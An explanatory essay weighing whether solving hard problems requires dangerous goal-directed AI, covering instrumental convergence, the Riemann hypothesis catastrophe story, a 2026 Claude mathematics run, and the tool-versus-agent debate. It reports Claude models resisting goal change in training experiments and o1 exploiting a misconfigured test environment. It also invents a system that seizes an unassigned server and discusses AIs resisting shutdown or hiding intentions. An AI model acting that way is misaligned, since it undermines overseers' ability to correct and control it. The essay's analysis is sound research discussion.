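# Predictions that strong problem-solving requires goal-directed AI, and how they fared

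## What the classical claim says and how it can be scored

Since the 2000s, writers on AI risk have argued that a machine able to solve very hard problems would have to be goal-directed, and that such a machine would be dangerous. To solve a hard problem, they reason, a machine must choose its actions by their consequences. A machine that does this well will find money, computing power and its own continued operation useful, whatever its final goal. People control those things, so the machine has a reason to get around people. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard written form between 2008 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California built much of their work on it.

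The argument took shape before large language models, which learn by predicting text. These models have since reached gold-medal scores on olympiad mathematics and produced new theorems, mostly in sessions whose only result was a written proof. Some people think this refutes the argument, and others reply that the argument was never about such tasks. Much of the disagreement arises because the argument has stronger and weaker versions, and a result can refute one without refuting another.

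### Choosing by consequences

The central term is consequentialism, which in AI writing means a way of choosing actions. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines a system as consequentialist when it does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y. For example, a burglar is consequentialist in this sense if he watches a house for a week because he expects that to help him break in. This usage is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name, which holds that the right act is the one with the best results.

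The same entry lists what people assume when they predict the behaviour of a "paperclip maximizer", the field's stock imaginary machine, whose only goal is to make more paperclips. The prediction that this machine will improve its own mind assumes that it can forecast what happens if it does and if it doesn't, that the two forecasts differ in the number of paperclips, that it ranks outcomes by that number, and that it outputs the action with the better forecast. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction no longer follows.

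The most direct way to build such a system is search, which generates candidate actions, scores each by its predicted result, and keeps the best. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent called PlaNet. One learned model estimates the current state of PlaNet's environment, a second, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a third, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward a state brings. At every time step, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the second model to predict the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards, and shifts its next batch of candidates toward the sequences that scored well.

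A chess program that looks many moves ahead does much the same thing with legal moves. By Arbital's definition it is also a consequentialist, but a domain-bounded one, because it considers only chess moves and predicts only their effects on the board. People can also predict effects in other domains. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, wins the tournament and its prize money, rents a car with the money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. The worry about AI is mostly about systems that can link events across domains like this.

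Behavior can look as if it was chosen by forecasting its results when it was only selected because it worked before. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. Spiders weave webs that catch flies because the webs of earlier spiders worked and their genes spread, without anyone foreseeing the flies. A program that learns the video game Pong by trial and error may likewise just repeat whatever won last time. The difference shows when the environment changes. For example, human genes did not adjust when people invented birth control. Training a neural network is selection of this kind, but the resulting network may or may not also forecast internally. The Arbital entry warns that strong enough selection may produce real consequentialism, as natural selection eventually did when it produced people.

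For a sharper definition there is Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, a report that two MIRI researchers wrote in their own names. Let $a_{0..t}$ be a system's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ a short run of later states of the world, and $g$ whether it reached its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

$$\mathrm{MI}(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

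where MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. In words: once you know how things turned out, learning what the system did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "Cure this patient's cancer" is like that. "Always act kindly" isn't, since you can judge it from the actions and hardly need the outcome. Barnett and Gillen call the second sort a constraint, and they think most real goals combine the two, as chess does with its rules of movement and its checkmate.

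A goal-directed agent is a system that keeps steering toward an outcome as circumstances change. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Barnett and Gillen give the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but stays down after a hard shove.

### Why different goals call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that certain tendencies would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. He made his case with the example of a chess robot, and the transcript of his March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the steps of the argument most plainly.

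Omohundro starts by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Those actions can include changing itself. Rewriting its own software is attractive because a better algorithm would help with everything it does later, but a careless change could alter its goal and spoil all its later actions. The system therefore has reason to clarify its goal, and Omohundro expects it to end up with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. He relies on a theorem from economics: an agent whose choices don't fit some utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next, wasting fuel.

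Omohundro derives the remaining drives from the robot's goal of playing chess. If its utility function changed, the robot would stop promoting its present goal, so it protects the function. It cannot play chess while switched off, so it resists being switched off. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so it acquires them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others. Omohundro concludes that, without careful design, the machine will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

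People objected, often loudly by Omohundro's account. One objection, in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research group at Utrecht University, is that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. This is true of chess programs but not of Omohundro's robot, which by his definition acts in the world. His later one-sentence version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), depends on the robot being able to connect two facts, that its goal is good chess and that being off means no chess. A program whose options are the legal moves cannot represent the second fact. The goal in these examples is also open-ended. The robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gets utility for winning as many games as possible, so it always has a reason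 to stay switched on for another game.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated this as two theses. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The wiki entry *Instrumental convergence* adds to the paperclip example by arguing that machines whose goals are diamonds, only keeping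 a button pressed, or a flourishing galactic civilisation would all seek to move matter and energy efficiently.

Bostrom's thesis is more careful than its reputation suggests. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nearly everyone has a reason to file tax returns, since doing so helps with their other plans, but people don't have a drive to file them. His argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future". Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove irrationalities whenever doing so took few enough resources. Bostrom thought an agent would lose little by keeping some incoherent beliefs, ones that break the rules of probability, if it expected to meet nobody who would exploit them through bets. He also allowed that an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may not find it worthwhile to gather them.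 Still, a modest goal doesn't guarantee safety. In a footnote, he imagines a machine that must make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

How far into the future a goal extends therefore matters a great deal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and point out that survival helps the coffee-fetcher only until the coffee arrives. They also report a mathematical version of convergence by Alexander Turner and co-workers, who defined a state's "power" as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner's group proved that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward high-power states. The theorem describes optimal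 behaviour, though later work extends it to some suboptimal policies. It does not establish whether training will produce a system that plans toward distant goals, which is the question language models bear on.

### How language models are made and run

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This stage doesn't reward the model for affecting the world. But much of the text was written by people trying to achieve something, and predicting it well takes some understanding of their goals. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence from Jacob Andreas that language models represent the goals of the people they imitate.

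The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score may come from a second model that developers fitted to human judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests. Programmers don't build in a forecasting component like PlaNet's, so if a language model plans, it learned to, and the planning happens somewhere in its weights and activations. Networks can, in principle, learn to plan. Ngo and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with no built-in planner, including one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, developed planning, and the skill could carry over to harder puzzles than those in training. Those were small game-playing networks, and in their March 2025 revision Ngo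 and colleagues took no firm stance on how much language models do the same, which was still an open question.

An episode is one run of a model, from the prompt to the final output. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged during an episode, and the next one starts afresh unless outside software has saved notes. A scaffold is software of this kind, which gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, let users turn a chat model such as GPT-4 into a system that wrote down goals, made plans and took actions, all in text. The same weights can answer a single question in one product and carry out tasks for hours in another, so we can't tell whether a model is goal-directed without knowing how it is being run.

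Reinforcement learning scores what happens within an episode, which is a weak reason to expect models not to have goals that extend beyond it. Ngo and colleagues discuss experiments from 2024 in which Anthropic's Claude models explicitly planned beyond the end of the episode to keep training from changing a goal they had learned. Models can also take instrumental steps within a single episode. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, during a test task, found a misconfigured part of its programming environment, used it to reach hidden information, and finished the task in a way nobody had intended. These are small cases, and researchers arranged some of the situations, but they are enough to rule out the idea that a text predictor can't take indirect steps toward a goal.

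### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the classical argument is the necessity version, the claim that no system can solve very hard problems without dangerous goal-directedness. Barnett and Gillen come closest to it in print. They call a task hard if it has an enormous space of possible action sequences, of which very few succeed, if people can specify it only by its outcome, and if it presents new obstacles of many different kinds. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They reason that an AI can't have memorised a response to every obstacle, because there could be arbitrarily many. It must therefore work out responses as it goes, and it can judge them only by the outcome it is aiming for.

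This is a decent argument for goal-directedness of some sort, but even Barnett and Gillen make a weaker claim about danger. They allow that a powerful AI could have constraints on its behaviour, and they write that an aligned or safely constrained one is "not impossible", though unlikely with current methods, because training on behaviour only loosely determines a system's goals. Fermat's Last Theorem is the only item on their list that needs no laboratory, factory or launch pad, since the end product is a text. A machine that produced a proof on that scale and then stopped would be stronger evidence against the full necessity claim than any number of olympiad medals, because an olympiad paper takes hours and Barnett and Gillen have in mind work that takes years.

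That weaker claim, the default version, is that harmless solvers of very hard problems may be possible, but modern machine learning will find the dangerous, goal-directed kind first. In support, Barnett and Gillen argue that working out in advance how to meet every obstacle would take a huge amount of computation, and that a system needs far less if it stores the target outcome and computes its response on the spot. Ngo and colleagues add that planning makes good use of limited data, and that developers will increasingly build networks that can support it. Arbital's wiki entry similarly suggests that perhaps nobody can develop a sufficiently advanced machine early enough unless some part of it chooses actions by their consequences.

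The necessity version implies the default version, because if every solver of very hard problems is dangerously goal-directed, the first one built will be too. So if the default version is false, the necessity version is false too. But one harmless solver, built late and at great expense by unusual methods, would refute the necessity version without refuting the default version.

On the horizon version, goal-directedness grows with the length and openness of the tasks a system can do. Nate Soares tied "wanting" to long tasks in a 2023 post, and Ngo and colleagues had already suggested that goals of wide scope might appear if developers trained models directly on tasks with long time horizons or many available strategies, such as original research or running a large organisation. A long-horizon task is one that takes a skilled person many hours, days or longer. The horizon version is compatible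 with a model that proves a theorem in one sitting and shows no sign of having goals. The evidence against it would be a run of systems that handle longer and more open tasks without becoming more persistent around obstacles, seeking more resources or resisting interruption more. It is also the mildest of the three versions about danger, since a system could become very persistent in pursuing exactly what its users asked for.

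### The scoring rule

Scoring a prediction requires the author's exact words and their date, the conditions the author attached, the outcome that would count against the claim, and what actually happened. Exact wording matters because some of the best-known forecasts come from chat transcripts, such as Yudkowsky's conversations with Richard Ngo in 2021, where people speak loosely and qualify themselves a few lines later. The date matters because any condition the author added after seeing the result is a revision, not part of the original prediction. If the conditions haven't been met yet, the claim is untested and can't be scored as right or wrong. For example, Barnett and Gillen said that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable and goal-directed, so GPT-4's good behaviour is no evidence against their prediction.

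Omohundro attached two main conditions to his 2008 prediction, that the system be sufficiently powerful and that nobody have explicitly counteracted the drives. "Sufficiently powerful" has no unit, so a defender could excuse any miss by saying the system was not powerful enough. But in the AGI-08 talk, Omohundro also said he expected a system to see why it should make its goals explicit if it had "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". That is a low bar, and a fair one to hold him to. A miss would then be a system that understands what switching it off would do, has the means to prevent it, has had no training against doing so, and lets it happen. The condition about training is harder to meet than the one about means, because developers generally train language models to defer to people. A model may therefore accept shutdown only because the counteracting worked.

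An invented case shows how the necessity and default versions of the claim differ. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2015, "No program will discover a new antibiotic unless it is an agent that pursues the discovery and resists interruption," and added that the program must start from the bacterium alone, without a shortlist from chemists. Nine years later, a company trains an ordinary neural network on known compounds. Given only the name of a bacterium, the network returns fifty molecules and halts. Chemists make all fifty, and one kills the bacterium. The network made no predictions about laboratories or off switches. The discovery meets her condition, and her claim fails in both versions. The necessity version fails because a program that was not such an agent made the discovery, and the default version fails because ordinary training produced a harmless solver first. If a scheming laboratory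 agent had made the first discovery, and the harmless network had followed a decade later after special effort, the necessity version would still have failed but the default version would have survived.

Suppose that a year after the network's success, the same company puts a different system in charge of a whole drug programme for four months. It orders chemicals, books contract laboratories and reads the results. When a supplier turns down an order, it opens an account with another. When its managers cut its computing budget, it moves its jobs to an idle server that nobody had assigned to it. These two systems count in favour of anyone who had already made the horizon claim, because the first showed no sign of steering on a short, closed task and the second showed a good deal of it on a long, open one. The forecaster's 2015 claim is still false. If she now writes an essay saying she meant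 long projects all along, it counts as a new claim, dated to when she wrote it.

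## The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

One of the oldest illustrations of instrumental convergence is a story in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the planet, or the whole solar system, into computers to work on the proof, and everyone dies. The story is a useful test of the classical claim because the task is pure mathematics and the requested output is a text. In 2026 AI companies reported work on this problem, so we can compare the story with a real attempt.

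The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another, and the inputs where it equals zero determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is that all of these zeros, except some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of 1/2. Nobody has proved or disproved it, despite a $1 million prize.

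### Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Sources usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. According to *Instrumental convergence*, he suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might seize all the planet's resources and turn them into supercomputers. Bostrom also names Minsky in an endnote to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, citing page 1039 of the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, but gives no date for the remark. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Without exact words or a date, we can't score the remark as a prediction of Minsky's.

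The earliest dated use of the story's name seems to come from a mailing list exchange in spring 2001, preserved in John Marlow's *Re: Singurapture* (2001). Marlow had joked that the only way to get rid of some problems is to get rid of us. Yudkowsky replied that this was a subgoal stomping on a supergoal, and referred him to the entry "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in a glossary. He then complained that Marlow had just reinvented the catastrophe. Even then, Yudkowsky said it was not a plausible failure for the kind of AI he had in mind.

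Yudkowsky (2001) gave his reasons that June in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out a design for AI that would benefit people and not harm them. Section 5.2.6 uses the Riemann story as an example of a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal (his word for an instrumental goal) defeats the supergoal (final goal) it should serve. He saw two ways this could happen.

Even an AI whose supergoal is people's good might convert the solar system by mistake, because it did not look far enough ahead or know enough to see that people would object. Yudkowsky thought simple safeguards would catch this. For example, the AI could estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect, and spend more computation checking the consequences when the number was large. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that if such mistakes were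 a serious problem, many small ones would appear in the laboratory first.

Alternatively, the builders might make solving the Riemann hypothesis a supergoal, perhaps the AI's only one. Yudkowsky attributed this to "sheer gibbering stupidity". A person who asks for a proof needs somebody to report it to, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. Builders who give the AI only the goal "solve this problem" leave out both conditions. But he noticed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same thing, because a fixed goal seems to them to have no loopholes.

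Bostrom's 2014 version starts from the mistake that Yudkowsky thought stupid. The AI's final goal is to evaluate the hypothesis, which it could achieve with either a proof or a disproof. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for efficient computation, including the atoms of the people who wanted to know the answer. All the damage comes from the hardware that the AI builds to find the answer, a kind of failure that Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

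The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's reassurance that a clever AI would notice the harm works only for an AI that already has human welfare among its final goals. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose final goal is to make people happy and which plans to do it by putting electrodes in their brains. He grants that this AI may fully understand that its makers didn't mean that, but it would still have no reason to act on what they meant, except to keep them from shutting it down or changing its goal too early.

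### The argument step by step

The argument has four parts, and the disaster needs all of them.

The thought experiment works only if proving the hypothesis is the AI's final goal and no other goal outweighs it. When a mathematician asks a colleague to prove something, the colleague also accepts many unspoken limits, such as not stealing money to pay for computer time. The AI in the story takes on the task without those limits. An AI that pursued the proof only to help the person who asked would have no reason to continue once doing so hurt that person.

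Then the AI must be better off with more resources, however many it already has. This is obvious for a goal like "make as many paperclips as possible", but less so for a mathematics problem, which is finished once there is a correct answer. The Riemann hypothesis suits the story because a single zero off the critical line would disprove it, but checking any finite number of zeros can't prove it. An AI without a proof can therefore always use another computer to check more zeros.

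Bostrom's more interesting point is that the AI has a reason to keep working even after it has an answer. This extends his earlier example of the machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. A sensible reasoner never assigns zero probability to having failed, since its sensors or memory might be wrong. So an AI told to make at least a million paperclips makes more, in case it has fallen short. Even one told to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 has a reason to keep working, and it might build computers to think about whether it has overlooked something.

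The reasoning is easy to write down for a proof. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the AI assigns to its answer being wrong, and suppose it gets utility 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it stops now, its expected utility is $1-\epsilon$. If another round of checking would lower the probability of error to $\epsilon'$, then checking is worth

$$(1-\epsilon') - (1-\epsilon) = \epsilon - \epsilon'$$

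The gain from another check, $\epsilon - \epsilon'$, is positive if the check helps at all, so the AI always prefers to go on. Suppose its goal also includes a penalty $c$ for each round. It then continues only while $\epsilon - \epsilon' > c$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a billion and $c$ at one in a million, it stops, because even a perfect check would gain at most one in a billion.

In theory, then, a small penalty in the AI's goal is enough to fix the problem, but it is hard to make the penalty cover the right things. A penalty for using processor time on the company's own machines does nothing to discourage the AI from using processors it gets hold of elsewhere. Bostrom allows that a goal might also penalise wide-ranging effects on the world, and he doesn't claim that no solution exists, but he argues that it is much easier to convince yourself that you have found one than to find one.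 He gives the example of an AI that settles for any plan with a 95 percent chance of success. The first plan it thinks of might be to do everything possible to maximise the chance of success, which would also meet the 95 percent threshold.

All of this assumes a system that compares stopping with continuing. An ordinary program that halts when a proof checker accepts its output doesn't make that comparison, so it stops no matter how much doubt remains.

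The AI also needs a model of the world that includes matter, computers and people. It has to recognize that having more processors would make it more likely to settle the hypothesis, and that some action it can take would get it more processors. A theorem prover that can only choose the next line of a proof can't do this, for the same reason that a chess program can't take steps to avoid being switched off.

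Finally, the AI needs the power to act on what it knows. Bostrom writes about a superintelligence with what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that nobody can stop it. He says these problems don't matter much for weaker systems, because people can control them and they can do little damage. But he adds that an AI without such an advantage might hide its intentions until it had one. That makes his version harder to test, because he would expect a weak system to behave well whether or not its goals were safe.

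### Claude's attempt in August 2026

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes what happened when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent.

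The work took two sessions in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the job. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts, and the model produced 31 million tokens (word fragments) over the two sessions. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

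The mathematics combined two existing lines of work. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the distribution of the zeros, but these assumed that the hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh recently made them work without the assumption, and Claude joined their results to a 2000 paper by Bombieri. It set up a quadratic form, a rule that gives each function in a certain space a number, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line negative ones. It then used an inequality that bounds the rank of the form, the number of independent directions that count, by its first and second moments. A simple inequality of this type is that a form with $r$ nonzero eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_r$ must satisfy

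$$r \ge \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum \lambda_i^2}$$

so two totals, which can be much easier to compute than the eigenvalues themselves, guarantee that there are many directions.

Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples, re-prove the result from scratch and download 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. It recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another staff member produced a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. There is good evidence that the theorem is correct, but the information about how the run was conducted comes mostly from Anthropic.

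The jump from 41.6 to 67.2 percent isn't progress toward a proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that there is "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis, even on a very optimistic view. Reaching 100 percent wouldn't prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros and exceptions could still exist if they became ever rarer. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0 percent of the whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of them. Anthropic doesn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

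Other companies' published work leaves the hypothesis open too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, also from August, covered different problems. Alberto (2026), a newsletter writer, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had so far tried other major problems without success. Alberto understood these to include Millennium problems, a group of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a result on a zero-free region, an area where the zeta function provably has no zeros. This narrows down where an exception to the hypothesis could lie but doesn't rule exceptions out.

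### How the run compares with the story

Someone typed in a harmless-looking goal for Claude, but Claude didn't behave as though it were its only final goal. When its direct attempt failed, it answered a related question instead. An AI that cared only about whether the hypothesis is true would have valued the 67.2 percent result only as a step toward the answer, and Maynard doesn't see it as one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the episode showed AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". This reflects well on its mathematics, but it also means that the typed goal only loosely constrained what the system did.

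Nothing in the reported prompt capped computing or time, yet Claude needed a person to tell it to continue, unlike the machine in the story, which wouldn't stop. Claude did use a lot of computation for a single question. Its subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, the same kind of work for which the story's machine would take over the planet, and it checked its own proof several times. But it finished checking and recommended a human reader, as a careful mathematician would. Anthropic mentions no attempt to get computing power beyond what the sessions provided. A company writing about its own product has some incentive to leave out such an attempt, but I'd expect one of any size to have been the main news.

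Claude probably had a model of the world. It was trained on a large share of the world's writing, including text about data centres, electricity and money, and it could explain why more processors would help with a search. Ignorance therefore can't explain its good behaviour, as it could for a chess program. Claude could also run commands and download papers, so it wasn't confined to a mathematical domain, but these abilities came nowhere near giving it a decisive strategic advantage.

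So Claude clearly lacked two of the four parts, the single-minded final goal and the power, and it showed no sign of an unlimited appetite for resources. Because it lacked the power, this run couldn't have ended in disaster whatever its goals were. The lack of a single-minded goal is more informative, because Claude knew enough to look for more computing resources and had tools it could have used to try.

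### A forecast about software or a warning about goals

As a forecast about mathematics software, the story predicts that a program able to do serious work on the Riemann hypothesis will try to take over the resources around it. Claude's run is evidence against that, but it doesn't show what a program able to prove the hypothesis would be like, because no such program exists. The proof may need something that current systems can't do. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the year's AI results are either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that none required an extensive new theory. Its two authors expect AI to get past this limit eventually, and guess that it will be sooner rather than later. If a system then proves the hypothesis in a bounded session and stops, the forecast will have failed completely.

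However, it is hard to find anyone who made this forecast. Minsky reportedly said only that such an AI "might" do it. Yudkowsky thought the scenario implausible for the designs he favoured, and Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Claude's theorem therefore does not refute any of them.

As a warning about specifying goals for a superintelligence, the story is untested, because nobody has built a system with the power it assumes. The reasoning from the assumptions to the disaster seems sound to me, because an agent that maximises only the probability of a right answer does have a reason to keep acquiring computers. It is doubtful whether anyone would end up with such an agent. In the story, the exact words of the request become the machine's final goal. With language models, the request is a prompt to a system that training has already shaped, and Claude treated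 it much as a person would treat a request from a colleague. That is some evidence that disaster from a literal reading of an innocent request is less likely than the story suggests, but it tells us nothing about goals that training might instil without anyone having written them down, which is where Barnett and Gillen put the danger.

So far, only Yudkowsky's 2001 remark about the laboratory can be scored, and only in part. He said that if subgoal stomps were a serious problem, we would see many small ones before a catastrophic one. Ngo and colleagues describe the o1 model's use of a misconfigured test environment, which is arguably a small one, since the model reached its target by a route nobody had intended. One case is far from "many", but it came from a system with tools and a task to finish, not one that had only a theorem to prove.

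## The dispute over whether AI could remain a tool

The machine in the Riemann story makes a plan and carries it out before anyone can review it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone expected advanced AI to work like that. After repeated requests for GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he did not recommend it. One reason was that the institute neglected the difference between an agent and a tool, which answers or advises and leaves action to people. If advanced AI can stay a tool, it could solve very hard problems with no reason to collect resources or resist shutdown.

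### A program that displays its answer

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two lists of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. The tool is not instructed to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky thought it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anybody.

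He thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In his essay, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. His main reason was that practically all software could run as a tool, including the programs that kept beating people in new domains. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before acting. If a programmer can separate those steps, they can leave out the code that carries out the highest-scoring action.

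Karnofsky favored tools because he thought they would be safer. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched on an extremely powerful agent, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked its goals, reasoning that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. People could inspect a tool's predictions and experiment. He also objected that the case for agents assumed its conclusion. Omohundro's definition of AI already includes acting on goals, so the drives he derives apply only to machines that are agents.

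Some people told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program had to be an agent. He answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others pointed out that scoring options well may require collecting data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and suggest how to collect more, and that people could gradually hand over data collection as they gained experience.

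The third reply Karnofsky had heard was that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't really dispute this. He said that anyone reckless enough to do so wouldn't slow down to use the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching agents. That is a fair point about where to donate, but it doesn't answer the objection to his forecast.

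### What the display has to do

Yudkowsky replied later that year. He went after a short program with which Karnofsky had illustrated his tool in a dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which grew out of Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). The program amounts to

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; U\big(\mathrm{predict}(a, D)\big)$$

followed by a step that reports $a^{*}$ to the user. Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains all possible actions, and $U$ is a scoring function that the program constructs from the user's request.

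Yudkowsky objected that nobody had explained how any of the parts would work, and that the difficulty lay there. No program can try every action in $\mathcal{A}$. Google Maps doesn't even try every route. Computer scientists took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they found it by working out the puzzle's structure and writing special programs. A tool that outdid humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, which makes it much more formidable than a loop that displays its result at the end. Because its search would be incomplete, its answer would depend on which plans were easy for it to find, as well as on what the user asked for.

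Reporting the answer is hard too. The true explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how making the tool favour answers that its user will understand and believe can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that he will die soon and that nothing can prevent it, and he kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

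Yudkowsky's worry that a program's advice could manipulate its reader applies only if the program picks its report for the effect it will have on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool does not do. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a similar distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An adviser can rank options by what would happen if the client took them, without favouring whatever the client is most likely to accept. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. Chat models are closer to Yudkowsky's worry than mapping software is, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can please a rater without being right.

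Karnofsky and Yudkowsky went on arguing in the comments about whether people could read a tool's reasoning. Karnofsky pointed out that he can understand Google Maps' display even though it doesn't think about a city as he does. Yudkowsky replied that it would be much harder to account for the predictions of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Language models have turned out more like Yudkowsky's example. Their developers can't print out a list of options with scores, because the network has no separate step that produces one. A model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also output and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

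Karnofsky wanted programmers to keep the code that scores possible actions and leave out the code that executes them. A chat model has no execution code to leave out, and it is a tool only until other software, called a scaffold, runs its text as commands.

Yudkowsky's remaining arguments were partly a defence of his institute. He said most software acts without asking, as when a car adjusts its own fuel mix or a trading program places orders in microseconds, and that people overestimate how much software gives advice because advice is the part they see. He argued that the institute was hardly negligent for not discussing tool AI, since the idea hadn't occurred to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other pioneers as the obvious answer. He also argued that a tool would need a model of the world that included its user, so building one safely would require much the same specialists.

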